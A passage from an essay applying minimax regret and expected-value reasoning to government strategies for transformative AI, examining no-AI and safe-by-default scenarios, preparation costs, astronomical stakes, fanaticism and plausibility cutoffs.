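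## Scenarios without transformative AI and the cost of preparing

In the base table, the scenario without transformative AI strongly affects the choice, while Doom has no effect on it. Safety work achieves nothing without transformative AI, so each option's regret is the number of points it scores below Full speed, which is 6 for Moderate safety and 25 for Heavy preparation.

Heavy preparation loses only because of those 25 points. Its next-largest regret is 3, in the doom scenario, whereas Moderate safety has a regret of 20 if safety work decides the outcome. Heavy preparation would therefore win if it wasted less than 20 points. An analyst who overestimates the waste by more than a quarter will recommend the wrong strategy, even if the rest of the table is right.

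An expected-value calculation can be far less sensitive to this estimate. Suppose the government puts the chance of no transformative AI at 20 per cent, the chance that safety work decides the outcome at 80 per cent, and the chance of the doom scenario at zero. Heavy preparation then has a higher average payoff than Moderate safety unless it wastes more than 86 points. Under minimax regret the threshold is 20 points, whether the chance of no transformative AI is 20 per cent or one in a thousand.

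The waste also depends on Full speed's payoff. The figure of 50 assumes that racing towards a technology that never arrives costs little, but companies and governments could lose heavily on the data centres they build for it. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning without a firm arrival date, Toby Ord (2026) mentions a burst bubble as one way that today's top AI companies could lose their lead by 2035. If Full speed's payoff in the no-AI scenario were below 45, the benchmark would fall too, and Heavy preparation would win because its regret would drop below 20, even though its own payoff had not changed.

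### Who still expects no transformative AI

Most forecasters expect very capable AI this century, but few are certain of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

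The other 20 per cent is only a rough guide to the chance of no transformative AI. The panel might fail to agree about a system that had already transformed the economy, or the system might cost more to run than the survey's definition allows. AGI could also exist for years without changing society much.

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 161 people answering *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) together gave an 11.7 per cent chance of a date after 2100, with a median of November 2039. Aldred and Barnett (2023) wrote the question, under the short title *Transformative AI Date*. In February 2026 it had 169 forecasters and a median of May 2040. Ord similarly gives an 80 per cent chance that transformative AI is between 3 and 100 years away, which leaves about 10 per cent for more than a century.

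Forecasts vary partly because they use different definitions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance of a "yes" to Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), which sets a much narrower test. At the other extreme, Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2116 for the full automation of labour, but 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Full automation takes longer because businesses also have to adopt the machines.

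Slow adoption is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. Their view doesn't fit the base table well, because a technology as important as electricity could transform society gradually. Many of the institute's experts expect something similar. On a scale of technological importance, they gave AI a 35 per cent chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, and another 35 per cent chance of ranking with agriculture or higher.

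The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. That is a reason to put the chance of no AGI this century below 20 per cent. Dropping the scenario would take much stronger evidence, because Savage's imaginary investigator leaves out only opinions that colleagues would surely think absurd.

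Preparation can also be wasted if transformative AI arrives late. Combining the panel's medians gives only about a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2065. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that another nine years could bring different leading companies, technologies and governments. A safety programme designed around today's companies might be of little use by then. But a new research field or a generation of trained students takes some years to produce results, and Ord thinks such work could be very valuable if AI is slow to arrive. Whether a late arrival should be grouped with the no-AI scenario therefore depends on what the government funds.

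### What preparation costs

The simplest cost is the safety budget. In 2025 research cited by Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Charles Jones studied how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The answer depends on how likely and how severe the danger is. For the scenario without transformative AI, an analyst instead needs to know what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere, minus the value of any safety work that remains useful.

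If more than 5 of Heavy preparation's 25 wasted points turned out to be recoverable, its regret would fall below 20 and it would win. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that work aimed at an early arrival builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI took longer. It adds that some work for a late arrival can't be delayed without loss, so concentrating on an early arrival also has a downside.

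Gan instead estimates the services that an AI company's customers lose. The paper considers a regulator who promises to cap each company's monthly risk of catastrophe at about 1.6 per cent and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. As in Gan's work on compute shares, the company starts with an AI that can automate coding, and going ahead at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

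To keep both promises, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. This now requires a smaller share of its computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. After a year the company has four times as much, so one eighth of it can do the work that half did before. The company can divide the rest between customers and more safety research.

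| Policy | Months of safety research first | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Cheapest policy that keeps both promises | 7.5 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
| All spare computing power to safety | 12 | 13% | 100% | 2% |

These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fits its productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises, however much service customers give up. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. Gan finds that fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company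 would spend longer with each dangerous model.

The five-year losses look small largely because the model assumes rapid growth, which makes services in the later years worth far more than what customers lose at the start. Under the last policy in the table, customers receive nothing for 30 months. By Gan's formula, they would lose 16 per cent of five-year value if AI models never improved, and about half if computing power also stopped growing.

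Gan doesn't convert lost services into risk, but a regret table requires a common scale. Moving from the policy that loses the fewest services to the safest one reduces the risk by about 6 percentage points but loses another 9 per cent of five-year services. Somebody has to decide whether that is a good trade. The 20-point threshold in the base table depends on a similar judgment, because it compares resources wasted in one scenario with protection gained in another.

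Delay also postpones benefits to people who may never use an AI company's services directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid progress could mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and ten more years of life expectancy. People who died during the delay would miss these gains.

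The lost services in Gan's model and the delayed medicine occur only in scenarios where transformative AI arrives. Gan's policies begin only once AI can automate coding, so a government that waits for that point loses no services if AI never reaches it. If transformative AI never comes, it produces no cures to delay. If it does come, these losses are pure waste only if it would have been safe anyway.

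### AI that is safe by default

The base table has no scenario in which transformative AI arrives and is safe whatever the government does. Suppose it had one, with invented payoffs of 200 for Full speed, 170 for Moderate safety and 90 for Heavy preparation. The two cautious strategies score lower because they delay the benefits. The regrets are 0 for Full speed, 30 for Moderate safety and 110 for Heavy preparation.

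| Scenarios left out of the four | Maximum regret: Full speed | Maximum regret: Moderate safety | Maximum regret: Heavy preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 30 | 110 | Moderate safety |
| No transformative AI this century | 55 | 30 | 110 | Moderate safety |
| Safe by default | 55 | 20 | 25 | Moderate safety |
| Both of these | 55 | 20 | 3 | Heavy preparation |

Moderate safety now wins with or without the no-AI scenario. In the base table, only that scenario kept Heavy preparation from winning, but delayed benefits can have the same effect. An advocate of heavy preparation who is certain that AI is coming therefore can't change the result by removing the no-AI scenario alone. They would also have to show that AI won't be safe by default, or that their programme wouldn't delay the benefits much.

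The 20-point threshold no longer applies either. Heavy preparation could waste nothing at all in the no-AI scenario and still lose, because of its regret of 110 when AI is safe. To win, it would need a payoff above 170 in that scenario. (Larger benefits from AI would raise these regrets further.)

Whether it could reach 170 depends on how the government prepares. A programme that only spends money costs roughly the same whether AI is safe or never arrives. A programme that slows development does much more harm if AI is safe than if it never arrives, because it delays the benefits for everybody. One of the rules in Gan's paper moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, so every new model arrives on time, but customers get fewer services in the meantime. Listing a single option called "Heavy preparation" hides the differences between these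 programmes.

The period over which the analyst counts benefits also matters. Suppose Full speed still scores 200 if AI is safe, and the analyst uses Gan's percentages for the losses, treating the cheapest policy as Moderate safety and the safest as Heavy preparation. Over five years, the regrets of these two policies in this scenario are 8 and 26, and Moderate safety has the lowest maximum regret in the full table, at 20. Over two years, they are 104 and 200, and Full speed has the lowest maximum regret, at 55. Customers lose almost the same amount of service under the cheapest policy over either period, because nearly all the loss comes in the first two years. That loss is a smaller percentage over five years because five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two. An analyst who fixes the benchmark at 200 for both periods therefore changes the scale without meaning to.

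The safe-by-default scenario has enough support to stay in the table. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median probability of catastrophe is 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures don't distinguish AI that is safe by default from AI that is safe because people worked on it, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility that heavy preparation would delay large benefits for little gain.

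### Measures that help whenever AI arrives

One way to avoid the argument about cost is to choose measures that are worth having on any timeline. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) lists some that he has advocated: independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. He calls these "minimal 'no regret' actions" because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

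All of those dates assume that powerful AI arrives. If it never does, the measures still cost something, and in a regret table any cost counts as regret if a cheaper option would have done better. Independent testing is a continuing expense, since Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release. Chip factories and power stations are expensive. They might pay for themselves without transformative AI, but they could also speed up AI development, which someone who wanted a halt would see as a drawback.

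Suppose a cheap package lowers any strategy's score by 1 point if transformative AI never comes or if doom is certain, and raises it by 4 points if safety work decides the outcome. These numbers are also invented. The government can adopt each strategy in the base table with or without the package.

| Strategy | Regret: no transformative AI | Regret: safety work decides | Regret: doom | Maximum regret |
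|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Full speed with the package | 1 | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Moderate safety | 6 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| **Moderate safety with the package** | **7** | **20** | **2** | **20** |
| Heavy preparation | 25 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| Heavy preparation with the package | 26 | 0 | 4 | 26 |

The package is worth adopting because it reduces Moderate safety's maximum regret from 24 to 20, but it is a poor substitute for a strategy. If safety work decides the outcome, Full speed with the package scores only 9, while Moderate safety without the package scores 40. A government that adopted the "no regret" measures and otherwise raced ahead would still have a maximum regret of 55.

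The analyst also has to list the strategies without the package. If every option includes it, the package changes all the payoffs within a scenario by the same amount, and the regrets stay the same as in the base table. The calculation then can't show whether the package is worth its cost.

Asked whether the measures would be sufficient if powerful AI arrived by 2027, Clark himself answered "almost certainly not!" Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that an arrival within one to four years could overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend. Cheap measures may therefore help least in the scenario where safety work matters most.

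Clark expected the stronger measures to be regrettable if AI took longer. Very strict security would make life unpleasant for a company's staff and slow its research, and companies might later abandon it. Mandatory testing before release would add friction and could provoke a political backlash, as he thought the debate over California's SB 1047 bill had shown. These drawbacks are real, but Clark gave no figures for them, so they don't settle whether the measures would waste more or less than 20 points.

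His last example was loud public warnings about particular misuses of AI. If the danger doesn't appear, people may take later warnings less seriously, and the warning itself may have given somebody the idea for the misuse. Ord similarly thinks that if transformative AI is slow to arrive, the public may dismiss those who warned about it, and he advises people to be less willing to say things that would discredit them in that case. A safety budget can be cut once it proves unnecessary, but lost credibility is harder to recover, and a government might need that credibility if transformative AI arrived decades later than the warnings had suggested.

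## Scenarios with very large stakes

So far, margins of about 20 points have decided the verdicts on Heavy preparation. Many people who write about AI think some scenarios matter millions of times more than others, and on that scale wasted safety budgets hardly matter. Since minimax regret gives even unlikely scenarios full weight, the scenario with the largest stakes can decide the verdict by itself.

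Suppose an analyst thinks the base table undervalues the scenario in which safety work decides the outcome, and multiplies its payoffs by k. The regrets there become 55k, 20k and 0. Heavy preparation's maximum regret is still 25, from the no-AI scenario, so it wins once Moderate safety's 20k exceeds 25, when k is above 1.25. At k = 1,000, Moderate safety has a maximum regret of 20,000, and the no-AI scenario no longer affects the choice. Heavy preparation would win even if it wasted 19,000 points there instead of 25.

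An advocate of speed can do the same with the safe-by-default scenario, where the payoffs were 200, 170 and 90. With all four scenarios in the table, the results are as follows.

| Scenario multiplied by 1,000 | Maximum regret: Full speed | Maximum regret: Moderate safety | Maximum regret: Heavy preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 30 | 110 | Moderate safety |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 55,000 | 20,000 | 110 | Heavy preparation |
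| Safe by default | 55 | 30,000 | 110,000 | Full speed |
| Both | 55,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 | Moderate safety |

When both factors are large, only their ratio affects the verdict. Full speed wins if the safety scenario's factor is less than 0.55 times the other factor, and Heavy preparation wins if it is more than 5.5 times the other. A tenfold change in the ratio can therefore move the verdict from Full speed to Heavy preparation, and published estimates of the stakes differ by far more than that.

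### Counting future lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might get 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ lives a second. If only biological humans count, with 10¹⁰ of them around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

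Bostrom concluded from this that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing the risk of never settling space ahead of settling it sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices could delay settlement by years or decades. Reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do now, have since produced other estimates. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gives at least 10¹⁴ expected future lives. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney call 10¹⁶ a typical figure at the lower end. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates about 10³⁰ lives, most of them digital, and 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions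 about expansion into space.

These are expected numbers, which already include probabilities. The figure of 10¹⁴ assumes a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives per century. In the scenario where humanity lasts that long, there are 10¹⁷ lives. An analyst who refuses to use probabilities can't enter 10¹⁴ in a regret table, because that figure includes the 0.1 per cent probability. They would have to enter 10¹⁷, and the scenario would count a thousand times more than it does in the estimate.

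### Counting only people alive today

On the simple *person-affecting* view used here, only the interests of people who already exist count. This makes speed matter more, because people who die while waiting for a safer technology never benefit from it. Bostrom (2026) works out how much more in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

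In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. Most of that tolerance comes from the very long lives. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

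The choice is different if waiting makes the technology safer. Bostrom writes the expected years of life from a launch at time t as

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term covers the years people live before the launch, and the second covers the years after it. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before and m₁ = 1/1,400 after, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. In the model, waiting is better until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), at which point launching is better. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19 per cent.

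*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports the best delay for many starting risks. The delays used here are for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Risk removed each year | Years of life only | With future years discounted at 3% a year | Also with life after launch twice as good | Also with diminishing value of extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
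| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom also considers cases where safety progress speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system. In many of these cases, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick can't wait long.

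He finds that a better life after the launch shortens the best delay, but that the effect levels off. With 10 per cent progress and 3 per cent discounting, making life twice as good shortens the delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. By the same model, making it ten times as good would shorten the delay to about 4.1 years, but making it 1,000 or 10,000 times as good would only shorten it to about 3.6. Once life after the launch outweighs everything before it, any further improvement multiplies what people lose by dying before the launch and what they lose in a catastrophe by the same factor. The levelling off seems to contradict the scaling examples, but it corresponds to the last row of the scaling table, where both scenarios grew together and the verdict stayed the same.

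Bostrom leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret programmes or lasting for ever. For a regret table, the paper is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on which people are counted. In his formula, a year's delay takes 34 expected years of life from each living person if AI would be safe anyway, while one percentage point of extinction risk reduces each person's expected life by 14 years. Avoiding a percentage point of risk is therefore worth about five months of delay, compared with more than 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

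Suppose a government can launch superintelligence now or wait ten years. In one scenario it is safe either way. In the other, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent now and 20 per cent after the wait. (These risks are invented.)

| Who counts | Regret of launching now, if AI is dangerous | Regret of waiting, if AI is safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (years of life per person) | 181 | 301 | Launch now |
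| All future lives (equivalent years of delay) | 300 million | 10 | Wait |

The two analysts agree on the scenarios and on the risks within them. Under expected value, strong enough evidence about which scenario holds could also lead them to agree on the policy. The first would wait if the probability of the dangerous scenario were above 62 per cent, and the second would launch if that probability were below about one in 30 million. Under minimax regret, no such evidence could change either analyst's choice.

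### Fanaticism and worse than fanaticism

Very large stakes also cause problems for expected value. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines Fanaticism as the claim that, for any sure gain and any tiny probability, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better. In the paper's example, you can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life by distributing bednets, or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states the principle for disasters: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

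In a finite version of the bednet case, suppose the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving V lives and the bednets would save one. Expected value favours the research only if V exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. Choosing the bednets has a regret of V − 1 if the research would have worked, and choosing the research has a regret of 1 if it would not. Minimax regret therefore favours the research whenever V exceeds 2.

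The base table shows the same difference. If the safety scenario had a probability of one in a million and transformative AI otherwise never came, expected value would prefer Heavy preparation to Moderate safety only for k above 950,000. The minimax regret threshold is 1.25 at any probability. Because expected value multiplies the stake by its probability, an advocate has to justify a larger stake for a less likely scenario.

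Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why Fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance that the ticket works. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the man's chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹. Any theory must accept such long shots (which they call recklessness), refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk (timidity), or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

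An agent who maximises expected value accepts all the trades. So does one who minimises maximum regret, assuming each ticket works only where the previous one would have. But if each trade cut the chance of success by 95 per cent, the expected-value maximiser would refuse the first one, since ten times the years at a twentieth of the chance is a loss, while the regret minimiser would still accept them all.

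Wilkinson defends Fanaticism by arguing that the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. That argument doesn't support minimax regret, which makes no such trade. He also assumes that one gamble is better than another if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of payoff, and minimax regret can violate this assumption. Suppose gamble A pays 2 in one case in a million, 1 in one case in a hundred and 0 otherwise, while gamble B pays 0, 2 and 1 in the same cases. B is more likely to pay at least 1 and more likely to pay 2, but minimax regret picks A because A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 2.

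A supporter can fairly reply that nobody should use minimax regret where the probabilities are known, but this only partly answers the objection. Someone who can't decide whether a scenario has a 10 or a 30 per cent chance may still be sure that it is more likely than one in a million, and the rule can't use that knowledge.

### A ceiling on value

One repair is to use a *bounded utility*, a measure of value that can't rise above some ceiling however good the outcome is. Suppose the safety scenario's payoffs of 5, 40 and 60 stand for 5, 40 and 60 per cent chances of a future worth 100, with nothing otherwise. Raising the value of that future to 100,000 gives the earlier result for k = 1,000. With a ceiling of c, the future counts as c, and Moderate safety's regret is 0.2c. Heavy preparation wins if the ceiling is above 125, and Moderate safety wins if it is between 50 and 125. (A lower ceiling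 would also cut into the no-AI payoffs.)

The ceiling stops ever larger estimates of the future from changing the verdict, but the choice of strategy now depends on how high the ceiling is. The ceiling also has to be applied to each outcome before averaging. An analyst who multiplied the three averages by 1,000 and then capped them at 100 would give every strategy 100 points, treating a 5 per cent chance of a great future as equal to a 60 per cent chance. The scenario would then have no regrets, and Full speed would win.

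Valuing each extra year less than the one before isn't enough, because the total can still grow without limit. A ceiling on total value leads to timidity. Beckstead and Thomas object that how close the world is to the ceiling can depend on distant places that nobody can influence. Under such a ceiling, if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value. They are even more doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Without that limit, a scenario of vast suffering could still dominate the table.

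### Measuring regret in proportions

The other way to remove the factor k is to measure regret within each scenario as a proportion. The analyst can divide the regret by the benchmark, or by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, which puts every scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Scenario | Share of benchmark: Full speed / Moderate / Heavy | Share of range: Full speed / Moderate / Heavy |
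|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI this century | 0% / 12% / 50% | 0% / 24% / 100% |
| Safety work decides the outcome | 92% / 33% / 0% | 100% / 36% / 0% |
| Doom whatever we do | 0% / 33% / 100% | 0% / 33% / 100% |
| **Maximum** | **92% / 33% / 100%** | **100% / 36% / 100%** |

Moderate safety wins on both measures, and multiplying any row by 1,000 changes none of the percentages. But the share-of-benchmark measure makes the doom scenario matter again. Heavy preparation loses all 3 of the points available there, which is a larger share than Full speed's loss of 55 points out of 60. If Moderate safety also scored 0 in the doom scenario, Full speed would win on this measure because of a 2-point change in a world that is lost anyway. Dividing by the benchmark treats losing a third of what was possible as equally bad whether the loss is one point or 20,000.

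It also requires payoffs to have a meaningful zero. Adding 110 points to every payoff in the safety row leaves the differences between the strategies unchanged, but it reduces Full speed's regret there from 92 to 32 per cent of the best payoff, so Full speed wins. Planners who adopted minimax regret so they could ignore costs common to every option would have to estimate those costs.

Dividing by the range solves that problem, since a constant added to a row cancels out. But it gives the gap between best and worst equal weight in every scenario, so the 3-point gap in the doom scenario counts as much as the 55-point gap in the safety scenario. Any strategy that is worst in some scenario also has a maximum regret of 100 per cent. Full speed and Heavy preparation are each worst in at least one scenario and Moderate safety never is, so Moderate safety wins whatever the exact numbers are.

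Bad options can also change the result. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan that scores −50 if transformative AI never comes, 5 if safety work decides the outcome and −97 in the doom scenario. The plan is never better than Full speed, so it would not change the result under ordinary minimax regret. With rescaling it does, because it widens the range to 100 points in the first and last scenarios. Heavy preparation's maximum rescaled regret then falls from 100 to 25 per cent, below Moderate safety's 36, so Heavy preparation wins.

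### Breaking ties

A more modest repair leaves the regrets unchanged and breaks ties in maximum regret by comparing the next-largest regrets. For example, the four-scenario table, with both AI scenarios multiplied by 1,000, could include a wasteful version of Moderate safety that scores 4 instead of 44 if transformative AI never comes but is otherwise identical to the original. Both versions have a maximum regret of 30,000, so minimax regret ranks them equally, although the wasteful version is never better and sometimes 40 points worse. Their second-largest regrets are both 20,000, but their third-largest are 6 for the original and 46 for the wasteful version, so the tie-break selects the original.

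This makes the smaller scenarios count, but only when the largest regrets are exactly tied. If the wasteful version scored one point more when AI is safe by default, its maximum regret would be 29,999 and it would win, despite wasting 40 more points in the no-AI scenario. The value judgement is that the slightest difference in the largest regret outweighs any difference in the others. But an analyst can't learn anything from a difference of one in 30,000, because the large numbers are rough guesses.

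Treating near-ties as ties would help, but the analyst has to choose a threshold, and the resulting preferences can be cyclic. Suppose options A, B and C have maximum regrets of 100, 92 and 84, and next-largest regrets of 10, 20 and 30. The analyst ignores gaps below 10 and breaks ties by the next-largest regret. A then beats B and B beats C on the tie-break, but C beats A outright because its maximum regret is 16 lower.

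## Plausibility cutoffs and the return of probabilities

A scenario with very large stakes can decide the verdict only if the analyst puts it in the table. If the analyst admits every conceivable scenario, whoever imagines the most extreme one determines the choice. Suppose a critic claims that hostile aliens will arrive in 2100 and that only a civilisation that built advanced AI as fast as possible could repel them. The critic assigns payoffs of 1,000,000 to Full speed, 500,000 to Moderate safety and 0 to Heavy preparation. Full speed then has the smallest maximum regret, even if the stakes in the safety scenario are 1,000 times those in the base table. An opponent could respond with larger numbers for a scenario in which the aliens attack only civilisations that race, and nothing in the minimax regret rule stops the two from raising the stakes indefinitely.

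Most analysts would leave out the aliens by applying a *plausibility cutoff*, a rule that excludes scenarios judged too unlikely to count. But applying the cutoff requires a judgement about probability, and minimax regret was attractive because it didn't require any.

A small change in the cutoff can also change which option is chosen. With the safety scenario's stakes multiplied by 1,000, Heavy preparation wins if the table includes that scenario, and Full speed wins if it doesn't. No cutoff selects Moderate safety. If the government's advisers put the scenario's probability at 1 per cent, a cutoff of 0.9 per cent leads to Heavy preparation and a cutoff of 1.1 per cent leads to Full speed. Expected value would favour Full speed only if the probability were below about one in 5,800, assuming that transformative AI otherwise never comes.

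### What "plausible" means in practice

AI developers also plan around scenarios they call plausible, though without using minimax regret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including ones in which a system matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. The plan therefore concentrates on safety measures that developers could apply quickly to current systems, and leaves out foundational research that might take many years.

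The evidence for this assumption is largely a set of probabilities. Shah and colleagues cite Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and her 2022 revision, which gave it the same chance by 2030. They also cite Tom Davidson's estimate, based on the history of other technologies and research goals, of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The forecasts use different definitions, but they show how much a cutoff would matter. A 10 per cent cutoff would include early arrival on Cotra's forecasts and exclude it on Davidson's. The plan uses "plausible" to summarise the forecasts without specifying how low a probability would be too low.

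The plan excludes some scenarios for other reasons. It does not try to cover a sudden jump from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, partly because progress has not looked like that and also because developers would very probably fail to foresee some major problem. Shah and colleagues also assume that developers will keep using current methods, since a plan needs some model of how AI will be built. If progress under those methods stalls, they expect the plan's failure to do fairly little harm, because the dangers it addresses will have receded. If a new method replaces them, many of the plan's measures will no longer be appropriate.

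Leaving out the second possibility could therefore do far more harm than leaving out the first, even if the two were equally likely. A cutoff based on likelihood alone does not account for that difference. An analyst who leaves out a scenario because nobody knows how to plan for it may be using limited time sensibly, but in a regret table the omission has the same effect as assigning it a probability of zero.

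### Possibility without probability

Some philosophers think an analyst can judge whether a scenario is possible without judging how probable it is. Gregor Betz, who has written about climate forecasts, distinguishes futures that researchers have shown to be consistent with what they know, futures shown to be inconsistent with it, and futures not shown to be either. An analyst could use this classification as a cutoff by deleting only the futures shown to be inconsistent. This would require no probabilities, and both the no-AI scenario and the safety scenario would stay in the table.

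The unsettled futures are the difficult case. Deleting them may leave a real danger out of the table merely because nobody has studied it yet, but keeping them probably means keeping the aliens as well.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, suggests a test for some of these cases. When somebody argues from the mere possibility of a disaster, he asks whether the opposite effect is just as possible. Racing to build AI might help to repel aliens, but it might equally attract them, so the analyst can set both stories aside. The safety scenario passes this test more easily, because there are specific reasons to expect safety work to reduce the danger and no equally good reasons to expect the opposite.

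One objection is that "just as possible" sounds very much like "just as likely". If possibility has no degrees, any two possible effects are equally possible, and the test would dismiss almost everything. The test works only if the analyst compares how strong the reasons are on each side, which is close to comparing probabilities. Another objection is that, in practice, researchers treat a claim as "known" once they think the chance of error is small enough, so they have already used a judgement of probability to help decide which futures are consistent with their knowledge.

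A more radical objection is that people can always assign probabilities, since their choices between bets would reveal them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes this view as standard in economics but rejects it. It holds that uncertainty without probabilities, named after the economist Frank Knight, is real and may affect decisions about AI. But it also warns against simply eliminating the worst case, which can be very costly, sacrifice large benefits or create new risks that are themselves uncertain. So even if nobody can assign probabilities to the scenarios, it doesn't follow that the decision should be based on the worst one.

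Tests of possibility can remove scenarios that contradict established facts or have nothing in their favour. They don't help decide whether to include a scenario that is clearly possible but whose probability could be one in a hundred or one in a million. When the stakes are very large, the result of a regret table is most sensitive to whether scenarios of this kind are included.

### Weights instead of a cutoff

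An analyst can reduce a scenario's influence without deleting it. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, start with a set of probability distributions and give each a weight between 0 and 1, with the largest weight equal to 1. They score an option by

max{w(P) × expected regret under P : P in the set},

and choose the option with the lowest score. If all the weights are 1, the score is the largest expected regret under any of the distributions. If there is only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximising expected value.

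In the simplest case, each distribution puts all its probability on one scenario, and the distribution's weight multiplies the regrets in that scenario. If the safety scenario, with its stakes still multiplied by 1,000, has weight w and the other two have weight 1, the largest weighted regrets are 55,000w for Full speed, the larger of 20,000w and 6 for Moderate safety, and 25 for Heavy preparation.

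| Weight on the safety scenario | Full speed | Moderate safety | Heavy preparation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,000 | 20,000 | 25 | Heavy preparation |
| 0.01 | 550 | 200 | 25 | Heavy preparation |
| 0.001 | 55 | 20 | 25 | Moderate safety |
| 0.0001 | 5.5 | 6 | 25 | Full speed |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 25 | Full speed |

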